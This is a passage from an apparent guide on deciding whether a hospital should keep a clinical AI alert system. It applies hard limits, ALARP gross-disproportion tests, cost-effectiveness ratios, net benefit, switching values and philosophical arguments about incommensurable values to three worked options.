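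The Act bans some uses of AI outright, so an organisation that finds one among its systems cannot justify keeping it by its benefits. Most of the bans have applied since February 2025, and since 2 December 2026 they have included using AI to generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent.

### Gross disproportion

British safety law has a test that lies between a hard limit and an ordinary trade-off. Employers must reduce many workplace risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator, takes the meaning from *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal case about whether a mine's owner should have secured the roof and sides of a road. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains that the owner must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may refuse a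 safety measure only if there is "a gross disproportion between them".

If a measure costs $C$ and the reduction in risk is worth $B$, the employer must adopt it unless

$$C > kB$$

where $k$ is the point at which disproportion becomes gross. An ordinary cost-benefit test sets $k$ at 1. HSE has no formula for $k$, but records rules of thumb that its nuclear inspectors take from evidence to a 1987 inquiry: up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones. Suppose a hospital could pay £25,000 a year for a team to filter alerts, and values the reduced risk to nurses' health at £10,000. It would reject the team under an ordinary test but have to pay for it with a factor of 3, since the cost is only 2.5 times the benefit.

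According to HSE, an employer's ability to pay is irrelevant, and among options whose costs are not grossly disproportionate, the employer should choose the one with the lowest remaining risk. HSE also accepts that an existing plant may carry more risk than a new one, because changing it costs more and it has fewer years left to recover the expense. The same reasoning could justify keeping an old alert system that a hospital wouldn't buy today.

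Gross disproportion is heavily biased towards safety, but it is still a compensatory rule because a large enough cost can justify rejecting a safety measure. Safety engineers combine it with hard limits. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, describe the usual scheme of three regions: unacceptable risks, broadly acceptable risks, and risks in between that are tolerable only if they are ALARP. A hospital could treat workload in the same way. A score above 60 would be unacceptable. Between, say, 45 and 60, the hospital would have to adopt any measure that reduced workload unless the cost was grossly disproportionate.

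### The objection from risk

Frank Jackson and Michael Smith present the main objection to absolute limits in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (2006). In their example, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop it is to shoot the skier, who may be a murderer or may have no idea of the danger. Someone who believes it is always wrong to kill an innocent person must decide how likely the skier's innocence has to be for that rule to forbid the shot.

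If any probability is enough to trigger the rule, it forbids almost everything. A hospital that refused every option with some chance of causing a death would have to refuse all three, since nurses miss patients too. The rule would hardly ever apply if it required certainty.

That leaves a cutoff. Suppose the hospital permits an AI system only if the chance that it causes a death within a year is below 1%, and managers propose ten systems, each with a chance of 0.9%. All ten pass. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one system causes a death is

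$$1 - 0.991^{10} \approx 8.6\%$$

A proposal to install all ten systems as a package would fail, even though ten separate proposals with the same combined effect would each pass. Jackson and Smith reach this result with two skiers instead of ten systems. In *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk* (2010), Michael Huemer extends the argument to every theory on which one kind of reason always outranks another. He argues that such a theory risks being irrelevant to real decisions, being absurdly demanding, or permitting each of two acts but forbidding both together.

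One reply is to apply the cutoff to the whole set of systems. With a joint limit of 1%, each of the ten could have a chance of 0.1%, for a total just under the limit. Article 9 of the AI Act has a similar rule for a single system, whose overall risk must be acceptable as well as the risk from each hazard. The set is hard to choose, because the total depends on whether the hospital counts one ward or all of them, and one year or ten. An eleventh system might also fail only because it was added last.

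Another reply is that limits protect each person separately. If the ten systems serve ten different groups of patients, no patient faces a risk above 0.9%, so each has the protection the limit is meant to give. HSE takes a similar approach when it has employers assess risk for a hypothetical person, such as the one most exposed, though it also gives extra weight to accidents that could kill many people at once. This reply fails when the burdens fall on the same people. For example, ten systems that each add a tolerable number of alerts to one nurse's shift can together add more than the nurse can handle.

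An organisation can also adopt a limit without claiming that it is an absolute moral truth. It may do so because managers under pressure would argue away a more flexible rule, and accept that the limit will occasionally exclude the best option. Jackson, Smith and Huemer have a strong case against someone who thinks no gain could justify crossing a limit, but a much weaker one against a hospital that uses a ceiling as a policy, applies it to each person's total burden, and has a procedure for changing it.

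### Writing a limit that people can apply

A limit such as "staff must not be overburdened" will not screen out any system, because people can always disagree about whether staff are overburdened. A usable limit specifies five things.

| | Workload | Detection gap |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Average of all six scales of the NASA questionnaire, among staff who answer alerts | Difference between patient groups in how often staff recognise deterioration early |
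| Level | At most 60 of 100 | At most 8 points |
| Period | One year, with each ward also reported separately | One year, whole hospital |
| Required confidence | Measured average, if at least 70% of staff answer | Measured gap, with its margin of error reported |
| Exceptions | Chief nurse and a staff representative together, in writing, for three months at most | Hospital board, in public, for six months at most, and never where the gap is unlawful |

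The row on confidence is easy to leave out, but it can determine which options pass. Suppose that in a year 400 patients in one group and 100 in another deteriorate. Each measured gap then has a 95% margin of error of roughly ten points. If the hospital requires 95% confidence that an option's gap is below 8 points, it has to reject all three options, including Option A with its gap of 4. If it rejects an option only when it is 95% confident that the gap is above 8, it rejects none, not even Option C with its gap of 9. Comparing the measured gap directly with the limit avoids both results but will sometimes accept or reject an option wrongly. Measuring over a longer period would help more than refining the rule, because data on more patients would reduce the margin of error.

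The people who grant exceptions should be accountable for the burden and gain little from the system, which makes the manager who bought it a bad choice. Each exception needs a reason, an expiry date and someone outside the department to review it. These requirements are roughly what separates the waivers in M-25-21 from the ones Bowman criticises. Somebody also has to keep checking for breaches after the decision, as part of the exit conditions.

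### Testing the hospital's options, including the fallback

With measured figures and the two ceilings in the table, the screen gives this result:

| | A: keep as is | B: higher alert cutoff | C: stop, nurses score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload (at most 60) | 62, fails | 51, passes | 48, passes |
| Detection gap (at most 8) | 4, passes | 5, passes | 9, fails |
| Eligible | No | Yes | No |

Option A, the AI system, fails on workload, and Option C, the fallback, fails on the detection gap between patients. Many reviews would switch the AI system off after finding only the first failure, because they assume a familiar fallback is safe. A hospital that did this would relieve nurses of an excessive burden but create too much inequality between patients.

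Official limits often apply only to the AI. Under M-25-21, an agency that discontinues a system does not have to show that the older process meets the same standard. But the impact assessment must cover the effects of not using AI, and an agency can seek a waiver by arguing that compliance would increase overall risk. HSE's guidance on transferred risk suggests a more general principle. If a safety measure creates a new hazard for other people, the employer must control that hazard too, and should not introduce the measure if the new risk, even when properly controlled, is greater than the one the measure was meant to prevent. Switching off an alert system to relieve nurses is a measure of this kind.

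Even if the hospital keeps the AI system after rejecting Option C, it still needs to reduce the 9-point gap, because nurses will go back to scoring patients whenever the software fails. It might add a second check for the patients that scoring tends to miss.

Only Option B meets both limits, but Option A exceeds the workload ceiling by just two points and Option C exceeds the detection-gap limit by just one. There is a stronger case for treating the detection-gap limit as a hard one, because it protects a right and patients had no say. The workload ceiling is easier to defend if the hospital agreed it with staff when the system arrived than if a manager chose a round number. Excluding Option A means giving up 30 early recognitions a year, and the hospital can see that loss because all three columns stay in the table.

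### When no option passes

If the staff had insisted on a workload ceiling of 50, Option B, at 51, would also fail, and no option would pass. An organisation buying a system could then decline to buy one, but a hospital that already has patients must still use some method to watch them, even though every option fails.

The hospital should first look for another option. Raising the alert cutoff slightly further might bring Option B's workload down to 49, though the system would miss a few more patients, and running it only on some wards might do the same. The hospital should also recheck the figures behind the narrowest passes and failures, using the method it fixed in advance. If it rechecks only the failures or changes the method, it will tend to remeasure until it gets the answer it wants.

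If that doesn't help, the hospital's options depend on who set the limit. It cannot relax a legal requirement, so it may have to suspend the system and pay for a better fallback, such as more nurses. It can change its own ceilings, as long as the people they protect take part in the decision and the new level applies to every option. Raising the ceiling to 51 just because Option B scored 51 would fit the limit to the system's result instead of using it to constrain the system.

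In the meantime, the hospital has to use an option that breaches a limit. It can't choose by adding up the shortfalls, because a point of workload isn't equivalent to a point of detection gap. It can rank the limits by seriousness in advance, then breach the least serious one first and by as little as possible. This is one case where lexical priority makes sense. If unequal detection is the more serious breach, the hospital would run Option B under a three-month exception, tell the staff why, and use that time to get the workload below 50.

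## Comparing burden and benefit in one unit

Only option B meets the hospital's original ceilings. The calculation still includes all three options, because most organisations will have several left after screening and even this hospital would want to know what it gives up by applying its ceilings. The calculation uses false alarms as the unit of burden and assumes that the hospital will accept up to 40 of them for each extra patient recognised early.

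### False alarms per extra patient

The incremental cost-effectiveness ratio (ICER) is the extra cost of an option divided by its extra benefit:

$$\text{ICER} = \frac{C_1 - C_0}{E_1 - E_0}$$

Here $C_1$ and $E_1$ are the burden and benefit of the option under review, and $C_0$ and $E_0$ are those of the alternative. Health economists usually measure the burden as a cost in money, but the formula works with any measure of burden.

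| Comparison | Extra patients | Extra false alarms | False alarms per extra patient | At a rate of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A instead of C | 80 | 2,400 | 30 | Passes |
| B instead of C | 50 | 500 | 10 | Passes |
| A instead of B | 30 | 1,900 | 63 | Fails |

With an average of 30 false alarms per extra patient, Option A would pass if the hospital compared only keeping the system with stopping it. But that average combines two very different steps. Moving from C to B finds 50 more patients at 10 false alarms each, and moving from B to A finds another 30 at 63 each. The hospital's rate allows 1,200 false alarms for those last 30 patients, but Option A adds 1,900.

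An option therefore has to beat both stopping and the next best option. To apply this rule with ratios, an analyst lists the options from least to most burdensome, removes any that add burden without adding benefit, and calculates each remaining option's ratio against the one before it. The best choice is the last option whose ratio is no higher than the exchange rate.

When one step adds more false alarms per extra patient found than the next step does, the analyst has to drop the option between them and recalculate. For example, if Option B found only 310 patients, moving from C to B would add 50 false alarms for each extra patient found, and an analyst who stopped there would choose C. But moving straight from C to A would still add only 30 for each extra patient.

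Ratios are also easy to misread. A negative ratio can mean that an option finds more patients with fewer false alarms, or that it finds fewer patients with more false alarms. When the decision is whether to keep a system, the one already in use is often the most burdensome option, so the proposed change reduces both burden and benefit. Moving from A to B means finding 30 fewer patients and avoiding 1,900 false alarms. The ratio is again 63, but now a ratio above 40 favors the change.

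### Net monetary benefit

Analysts can avoid these problems by using the exchange rate to put benefit and cost in the same unit, then subtracting:

$$\text{NMB} = \lambda\,(E_1 - E_0) - (C_1 - C_0)$$

NMB stands for net monetary benefit, and $\lambda$ is the exchange rate. If the result is positive, the option is better than the alternative. The hospital measures cost in false alarms, so its $\lambda$ is 40, and it can divide the result by 40 to get an answer in patients:

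$$\text{A over C: } 80 - \frac{2{,}400}{40} = 20 \qquad\qquad \text{B over C: } 50 - \frac{500}{40} = 37.5$$

Both options are better than stopping, but B is better than A by 17.5 patients. Comparing A directly with B gives the same difference, since $30 - 1{,}900/40 = -17.5$. The baseline cancels out, so an analyst can compare every option with the same baseline and pick the one with the highest figure. At this rate the hospital loses nothing by setting ceilings, because it would have chosen B without them.

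This only works if Option B is among the options compared. A reviewer who saw only the figure of 20 for Option A would have recommended leaving the system as it is. Official methods can make it easier to overlook Option B, because they usually compare a technology with current practice without it. NICE, England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, normally leaves the technology under assessment out of the comparators. Its 2026 manual for health technology makes an exception when the aim is to compare different ways of delivering current care. The manual's example is a different threshold for an established test, which is the same kind of change as Option B.

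### Net benefit for tests and alerts

Decision curve analysis applies the same idea to tests and prediction models. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, calculate net benefit per person from true and false positives. With a further deduction for the burden of running the test, the formula is

$$\text{NB} = \frac{TP}{n} - \frac{FP}{n}\cdot\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - h$$

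$TP$ is the number of people the test correctly flags, $FP$ is the number it wrongly flags, and $n$ is the number tested. The threshold probability, $p_t$, is the level of risk at which someone would be undecided about acting. $h$ is the burden of testing one person, whatever the result, expressed in true positives.

The fraction $p_t/(1-p_t)$ is the reciprocal of the exchange rate. Vickers and colleagues give the example of a man who would have a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were 20% or more. At exactly 20%, a one-in-five chance of finding a cancer balances a four-in-five chance of an unnecessary biopsy, so he must consider a missed cancer four times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. By the same reasoning, accepting 40 false alarms for each true case means acting at a risk of 1 in 41, or about 2.4%.

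With $h$ at zero, the net benefit per 10,000 admissions is 302.5 patients for Option A, 320 for B and 282.5 for C, and the differences are the same as before. The threshold also helps to explain why A has a lower net benefit than B. Raising the cutoff removes 1,930 alerts, of which 30 (1.6%) are true, and the hospital has in effect said that an alert is worth answering only if it has at least a 2.4% chance of being true.

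People can easily forget $h$, and leaving it out can change the answer. The staff hours in the hospital's table all come from answering alerts. Suppose both versions of the AI system also required nurses to spend two minutes per admission entering data that Option C does not need. Over 10,000 admissions, this would take 333 hours, as much time as 2,000 false alarms. At the hospital's rate, that is equivalent to 50 patients. Net benefit would fall to 252.5 for A and 270 for B, and stopping the system would become the best option.

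Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, explain that an increase of 0.01 in net benefit is equivalent to correctly flagging one more person in every 100, with no more false positives. Option B's advantage over A is 0.00175, equivalent to correctly flagging about one more patient in every 570 admissions. They also show that net benefits calculated at different thresholds are not comparable except under special assumptions. If the ward managers evaluated Option A at 60 false alarms per patient and the finance department evaluated Option B at 40, the hospital could not compare the options from those results without such assumptions.

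### Where exchange rates come from

A wage is the easiest rate to obtain. NICE tells analysts to count changes in resource use in physical units, such as days in hospital, and then multiply by standard unit costs. If an hour of staff time costs the hospital £30, a ten-minute alert costs £5. Choosing A over B would then cost £9,650 a year, or £322 per extra patient. This method covers time but leaves out strain, broken concentration and patients woken needlessly. It also values every hour equally, although an hour lost on an understaffed night shift probably displaces more important care than one lost on a quiet afternoon.

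Employers can estimate the cost of some of the strain from what they spend to replace people who leave. In Medical Economics' *Cost is the wrong way to judge medical AI, physicians argue* (2026), Robert Wachter of the University of California, San Francisco, says the usual estimate for replacing a primary care physician is around $1 million. If a burdensome system caused one extra physician in every 100 to leave each year, it would cost the employer $10,000 a year for each physician employed. But it is difficult for the employer to show that the system caused a resignation. Turnover costs also measure the employer's loss, so they leave out exhaustion among people who stay.

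Another way is to ask people what trade they would accept, as with the biopsy. Their answers can reflect anything that matters to them, including burdens with no price. But the answers are hypothetical and depend on who is asked. A nurse who answers alarms all night would probably accept fewer per patient than a patient's family would. The analyst may not need an exact answer. Vickers and colleagues judged that men's thresholds for a biopsy probably lay between 10% and 40%, and using their prediction model to decide who got one did better across that whole range than giving a biopsy to everyone or to no one.

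Analysts can also infer a rate from what people already do. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of alerts in palliative care, takes its rate from how often true and false positives led to action. This method is weak because it treats current practice as correct. Under Option A, staff put up with 63 false alarms for each of the last 30 patients, but perhaps only because nobody offered them Option B. The same study bases its risk threshold on how many alerts would be manageable, in response to criticism that preference-based thresholds ignore limited resources. The hospital's rate also ignores limited resources, since it counts the tenth false alarm of a shift as no worse than the first.

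Governments and health agencies publish rates too, usually as a cost per quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in poorer health counts as a fraction of one. The current English threshold is £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY gained, but NICE applies it only in technology appraisals, which mostly concern medicines. NICE asked to use the higher range in all its guidance but was still waiting for a government decision on health technology and clinical guidelines. An alert system assessed under the health technology programme would therefore presumably be judged against the earlier range of £20,000 to £30,000.

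To use such a threshold, the hospital would have to know how much health an early recognition brings. Suppose it brings 0.02 QALYs on average, about a week in full health. At £25,000 per QALY, each early recognition is worth £500. Option A would then pass, at £322 per extra patient over B, although it fails the limit of 40 false alarms per extra patient. The results differ because the £322 includes only staff pay. If the hospital values an early recognition at £500 and accepts no more than 40 false alarms to get one, it is treating each false alarm as a cost of £12.50. Staff pay accounts for £5 of that, and the other £7.50 is an implicit price for interruption, strain and disturbed patients.

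The meaning of the official figure is also disputed. In *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative*, Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues (2026) argue that it should reflect the health that patients lose elsewhere when the National Health Service (NHS) pays for something new. They cite estimates that existing NHS services produce an extra QALY for about £13,000. At that rate, spending £1 million on something new that costs £30,000 per QALY gains about 33 QALYs but loses about 77 elsewhere. They say that the original range was based on judgement because there was no evidence on displaced health at the time, and that the government raised it under pressure from the United States and drug companies.

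NICE holds that in a tax-funded service the government should decide how much to spend on health, and the UK government (2026) has given ministers a limited power to set the threshold. This settles who may choose the threshold but does not answer the objection about displaced care. A hospital with a fixed budget has good reason to prefer the lower figure, because the money would come out of its other services. At £13,000 per QALY, an early recognition would be worth £260, and Option A would fail even if staff pay were its only cost.

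### What published evaluations find

Most published economic evaluations of medical AI are favourable. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *The value for money of artificial intelligence-empowered precision medicine*, reviewed 48 of them, published between 2013 and 2023 and mostly about diagnosis or predicting risk. They collected 46 base-case ratios, which rest on each evaluation's main assumptions. AI saved money in 26 cases and was cost-effective at the evaluators' chosen threshold in another 15, so 89% were favourable. The gains were small, with a median of 0.006 QALYs per person, about two days in full health. The median net monetary benefit was $212, with a QALY valued at one year's national income per head.

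There are several signs that the estimates are optimistic. Of the 40 evaluations that relied on models, 35% did not compare AI with the best available alternative, which is the same mistake as comparing Option A only with Option C. This seems to matter a great deal. Net monetary benefit was $665 per person lower (95% confidence interval $174 to $1,157) when AI was compared with the best alternative instead of usual care, while the average across all the estimates was $763.

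Many evaluators also assumed that people would use the system as intended. Of the 50 sets of results in the review, only 6 allowed for clinicians not following the AI's advice, and only 3 for people not using it at all. In 34, the evaluators gave no detailed breakdown of what the AI cost.

The evidence that funding biased the results is weaker. Zhang and colleagues are concerned that evaluations with commercial funding reported $248 more net benefit per person, but the confidence interval runs from $972 less to $1,469 more, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Their statistical model shouldn't be read causally in any case. For example, it associates each extra dollar spent on AI with $2.94 more net benefit, but one expensive tool for predicting opioid misuse may explain much of that.

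A hospital should not treat 89% as the probability that its own system is worth keeping. Very few AI tools get an economic evaluation. The Radiological Society of North America's article *Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption* describes a review led by Isabel Molwitz in which only 1% of 1,879 studies of AI in radiology met the criteria by quantifying economic outcomes. Eliot Siegel, who co-wrote a commentary on that review, says that current models largely ignore the costs of integration, cybersecurity, training and local validation. For a hospital that already runs a system, much of the cost of integration and initial training is sunk, but security and validation costs continue.

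### A threshold that needs local evidence

Even with an exact formula and an agreed rate, an organisation may lack the facts to put into it. Mikkelsen (2026), in *Deriving a Deployment Threshold for Benefit and Harm in Clinical AI*, examined this problem for a correction called whitening, which adjusts how a clinical search system represents text when it looks for relevant records. Across 13 configurations, whitening improved the search results in 6 and made them worse in 7. If a share $p$ of systems would benefit, applying it to all of them is worthwhile only when $p$ is above

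$$p^* = \frac{|d_{\text{harm}}| + K/M}{d_{\text{ben}} + |d_{\text{harm}}|}$$

Here $d_{\text{ben}}$ is the average improvement where the correction helps, $|d_{\text{harm}}|$ is the average loss where it harms, $K$ is the cost of applying the correction, and $M$ converts a change in search quality into money. The average improvement (0.0757) and the average loss (0.0766) were almost equal, so the threshold was 0.50.

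The price of the correction hardly affected this result, because $K$ was about €1,468 over five years and $M$ was €344 million in Mikkelsen's scenario. The result depended strongly on the relative value of benefit and harm. If an improvement is worth a quarter as much as a loss of the same size, the threshold rises to 0.80, and if it is worth four times as much, it falls to 0.20.

To use the threshold, an organisation has to know $p$. Mikkelsen looked at 55 published clinical systems of this type and found that nobody had evaluated any of them with the correction applied, so an organisation could not tell from the literature whether $p$ was above or below 0.50. This finding concerns one technical correction that most developers probably had no reason to test, and it doesn't show that evidence is missing for clinical AI in general. Mikkelsen also found that the effect on the same model could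 be good in one setup and bad in another, so knowing which model a hospital uses was not enough to predict it.

Mikkelsen proposes testing each system locally and applying the correction only where it helps. The burden of testing is then subtracted at every site, like $h$ in the formula for net benefit, while the burden of applying the correction is subtracted only at sites that use it. Testing is worthwhile if a site's prior chance of benefit is at least 21% with a test under one set of conditions, or about 7% with six sets.

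Testing on too little data can give the wrong answer more often than the right one. The test labelled about two-thirds of the harmed configurations as improved when it used 10 documents, but correctly identified 97% of them when it used 75. These figures come from repeated samples of two sets of 100 documents, so they don't establish a minimum number of documents for other settings. A hospital also has to decide whether better information is worth the extra testing.

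### Common mistakes in the sum

A common error is to use an average ratio in place of an incremental one, which can reverse the result even when the measurements and the exchange rate are sound. Option A produces 3,100 false alarms and finds 380 patients, or about 8 false alarms per patient, well below the limit of 40. But the hospital would find 350 of those patients under Option B anyway. The average can stay low even when finding the last few patients adds many false alarms for each one.

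Another mistake is to price unpaid time at zero. Suppose each false alarm leads to an examination and a blood test that take half an hour of a patient's time. The 2,400 extra false alarms under Option A would take 1,200 hours of patients' time, nearly three times the 413 extra hours for staff. The hospital's accounts would not include those patient hours, or the time a salaried doctor spends correcting notes at home in the evening. Of the 50 sets of results in Zhang and colleagues' review, 38 were calculated from the health system's perspective and 9 from society's, so most would have left out the time patients lost.

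Any reasonable price for unpaid time is likely to be more accurate than zero. If people can't agree on a price, the analyst can report the hours separately. Similarly, when costs and QALYs do not capture an effect, NICE recommends that analysts state clearly that the effect is missing, quantify it where possible, and discuss how it might change the result.

The opposite mistake is to count saved time that nobody uses. Moving from A to B would save about 322 hours a year, worth £9,650 at £30 an hour. Each of the 200 nurses would save a little over an hour and a half a year, ten minutes at a time. The hospital would spend less only if it paid for less overtime or fewer agency shifts.

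The time may still be valuable. As the York Health Economics Consortium's *Does saving healthcare professionals' time really save money?* points out, demand for healthcare is growing faster than the workforce, so nurses will often have something useful to do with ten free minutes. The hospital should then count the benefit as better care or a less exhausting shift, and leave the £9,650 out of its savings. It can count a cash saving only if it can name the budget that will shrink. The same test applies to the extra hours under Option A, which may never appear as spending but still take nurses away from other work.

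## Testing whether a single score can settle the matter

Option B has the highest net benefit at 40 false alarms per extra patient, but nobody can prove that 40 is the right rate. One member of the hospital's committee might prefer 20 and another 55. Before they debate the rate, the hospital should check whether it changes the choice. This comparison again leaves out the ceilings.

### The rates at which the choice changes

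Moving from C to B adds 10 false alarms per extra patient, and moving from B to A adds about 63. Option C is therefore best at any rate below 10, B between 10 and 63, and A above 63. (A overtakes C at 30, but B is better than both there, so the choice stays the same.) *The Green Book 2026* calls a rate at which the best option changes a switching value, and tells analysts to calculate switching values at least for the option they prefer.

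The hospital then compares these two switching rates with the range of rates that its members can defend.

| Rates members defend | B or C? | A or B? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 60 | B | B | Choose B |
| 15 to 100 | B | Depends on the rate | Drop C, with A and B still open |
| 5 to 100 | Depends on the rate | Depends on the rate | No answer from the score |

A committee whose members' rates range from 15 to 60 doesn't need to agree on an exact rate, because every rate in that range leads to B. If their rates range from 5 to 100, the score gives no answer. For ranges in between, the score can eliminate an option without identifying the best one. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, apply a similar standard to medical tests, recommending a test if it has the highest benefit across a range of preferences.

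Members should state their rates before anyone calculates the result, or they may adjust the range to suit it. *A reproducible open-data framework for interpretable breast cancer diagnosis and cytopathology education* shows how to do this. Its graph covers risk thresholds from 5% to 95%, but its interpretation is limited to a range chosen in advance, 5% to 30%. A missed cancer counts about 19 times as much as an unnecessary referral for further checks at the 5% threshold, and about 2.3 times as much at 30%. The model did better than referring everyone or no one over most of that range, but not at some defensible rates.

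Members can test whether they really hold a rate by working out what it commits them to. At a rate of 5, the hospital would spend at most 50 minutes of staff time to recognise one more patient early, and staff would ignore an alert with a 15% chance of being true. At a rate of 100, it would spend nearly 17 hours, and staff would answer alerts with a 1% chance of being true. Some members will change their minds when they see these figures. If others keep their rates, the chair should not drop those rates just because they spoil the result.

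The switching rates are only as accurate as the burden totals used to calculate them. Suppose again that both versions of the AI system require two minutes of data entry per admission, which in total takes as much time as 2,000 false alarms. Moving from C to B then adds a burden equal to 2,500 false alarms for 50 patients, or 50 false alarms per patient. Option B would be best only between 50 and 63, and the committee whose range is 15 to 60 would no longer have an answer.

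The sum also omits the detection gap, which is one point smaller under A than under B. For the member whose rate is 60, B leads A by less than two patients, so placing a modest value on that point would reverse the choice. The Treasury warns that no single summary metric is enough to judge value for money. Even when every defensible rate favours one option, the hospital still has to check whether anything left out of the sum could outweigh that option's lead.

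### An unknown rate and a disputed one

When the defensible range includes a switching rate, the remedy depends on why the range is so wide. Members may not know the rate or may disagree about it. They may object to setting one person's burden against another person's benefit. Or the values at stake may be incommensurable, meaning they have no common scale on which a rate could be defined.

The committee may not know a rate because it lacks facts, such as how much harm a late recognition does or how long a nurse needs to get back into an interrupted task. Both can be measured. The hospital needs only enough evidence to show whether the true rate is above or below a switching rate. If the switching rate is 60 and the range is 30 to 90, evidence that the true rate is below 60 settles the choice, but narrowing the range to 40 to 80 does not.

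People can agree on all the facts and still disagree about how many false alarms one patient is worth. A nurse may say 5, and a relative of a patient who died may say 100. The average is 52.5, which makes B the best choice. If the same two people gave their answers as patients per false alarm, they would say 0.2 and 0.01. The average would then be 0.105, or about 9.5 false alarms per patient, which makes C the best choice. The hospital's choice would therefore depend on whether it averaged false alarms per patient or patients per false alarm.

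A disputed rate requires a fair procedure, with the participants and the method for settling a deadlock decided beforehand. The score is still useful to the participants because it shows that the nurse ranks the options C, B, A and the relative ranks them A, B, C. B is the second choice of both, so they may well agree on it. Their agreement would be a good reason to choose B, but it would not show that 52.5 was the right rate.

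### Burdens and benefits that fall on different people

Suppose everyone accepts a rate of 40. Option A then has a net benefit over C equivalent to 20 patients, but no one receives it. Eighty patients are recognised earlier, other patients are woken for nothing, and nurses do the extra work. Someone who puts up with a painful hour at the dentist to avoid worse pain later bears the burden and also gets the benefit. Adding burdens and benefits across people treats them as if they were one person. Philosophers call this the objection from the separateness of persons, and it is best known from John Rawls's criticism of utilitarianism.

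The objection is weaker among the patients than it first appears. On admission, nobody knows who will deteriorate. In every 200 admissions, Option B finds one more patient early than C does and produces ten more false alarms. A patient could reasonably accept those odds for their own sake, so the calculation resembles one person's choice. This reasoning fails if one group of patients gets most of the false alarms and another gets most of the early recognitions, so the hospital has to look at the groups separately.

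It also fails for nurses. They answer the alarms, and their shifts get no easier however many patients the system finds. The hospital can offer them more pay, more colleagues or fewer other duties, but it can't assume that the benefit to patients already makes up for the nurses' extra work.

Giving some people's burdens extra weight doesn't answer the objection either. For financial effects, the Treasury allows analysts to multiply a group's gains and losses by

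$$\left(\frac{\text{median income of the population}}{\text{median income of the group}}\right)^{1.3}$$

with incomes adjusted for household size. A pound counts about 2.5 times as much for a group with half the national median. A hospital could weight a nurse's hour in the same spirit. But whatever the weight, a large enough gain for patients would still outweigh any burden on nurses, and a nurse who never agreed to the exchange has the same complaint as before.

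But a ban on all offsetting would rule out nearly every decision. Keeping Option A burdens nurses, and stopping it harms patients whose condition staff would then recognise too late. The objection makes better sense as a set of conditions on offsetting. With separate figures for each group, the hospital can see who loses and seek their agreement, with compensation if they want it. Where it can't get agreement, it can use a ceiling on workload to limit how much any one person has to bear.

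### The small-improvement argument

Some choices stay hard even for one person who knows all the facts and bears all the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* recounts an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. The argument goes as follows:

1. Neither career is better than the other.
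2. A slightly improved legal career, say with a little more pay, is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. Therefore the two original careers are not equally good either. If they were, anything better than one of them would also be better than the other.

Ruth Chang named the small-improvement argument and has done much to develop it. The argument also gives the hospital a practical test. Suppose a member can't say whether A or B is better. If the two are tied, cutting A's false alarms from 3,100 to 3,090 should make A better. If the member still can't choose, the options were not tied, and tossing a coin would wrongly treat them as if they were.

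The test can't identify the cause, though, because a member who merely doesn't know the right rate would answer the same way. Some philosophers think ignorance explains all such cases. Those who disagree offer three main explanations.

The simplest view is that the options are incomparable in the strictest sense, meaning that no comparison holds between them. Philosophers who accept this often appeal to the variety of values, but people can easily compare a great gain in one value with a trivial loss in another. An option that found 200 more patients and raised one more false alarm would be better, even with no exact rate for trading one against the other.

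Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposes that the options are comparable but "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. Chang's example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal. Chang then considers a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo, each slightly less creative than the one before, and ends with someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang holds that one small difference of a single kind can't make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

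We can build a similar series for the hospital by setting the detection gap aside and reducing the patients found under Option A from 380 to 350, one at a time. The last version finds as many patients as B with 1,900 more false alarms, so it is clearly worse than B. By Chang's reasoning, the original A must be comparable with B too. But if A was not originally worse than B, then at some step finding one fewer patient made it worse. If one small step can do that, it is not obvious why one couldn't also make incomparable options comparable. Several philosophers have objected to Chang's argument.

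John Broome holds that "better" is vague, as "bald" is. Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle it. In the same way, it may be indeterminate whether A is better than B, worse than B or equally good. Broome's argument that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability depends on a principle to which other philosophers have found counterexamples. A simpler argument for his account is that it needs no new relation between values, since everyone already accepts that words can be vague.

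The hospital doesn't have to decide among these accounts, because if any of them is right, more precise measurement won't reveal a hidden rate. But they suggest different attitudes to the choice. Someone who accepts vagueness can set a rate by convention, as a legislature sets an age of adulthood. If the options are on a par, Chang thinks that either choice can be justified, and that a person can then create a reason to stay with one by committing to it. If the options are strictly incomparable, Chang doubts that any choice could be objectively rational. Amartya Sen's standard is easier to meet because it only requires that no other option be better. Under that standard, the hospital could choose either A or B.

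### Preferences without a complete ranking

The usual theory of rational choice excludes such cases with an axiom called completeness, which requires a person to find at least one of any two options at least as good as the other. Two options can tie, but they cannot be left unranked. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, conclude that the small-improvement argument need not threaten rational choice, and arguably does so only if the ranking is complete. Under completeness, "neither is better" has to mean "equally good", so A and B are equally good, as are B and the improved A, yet the improved A is better than A. Without completeness, the three judgements are consistent.

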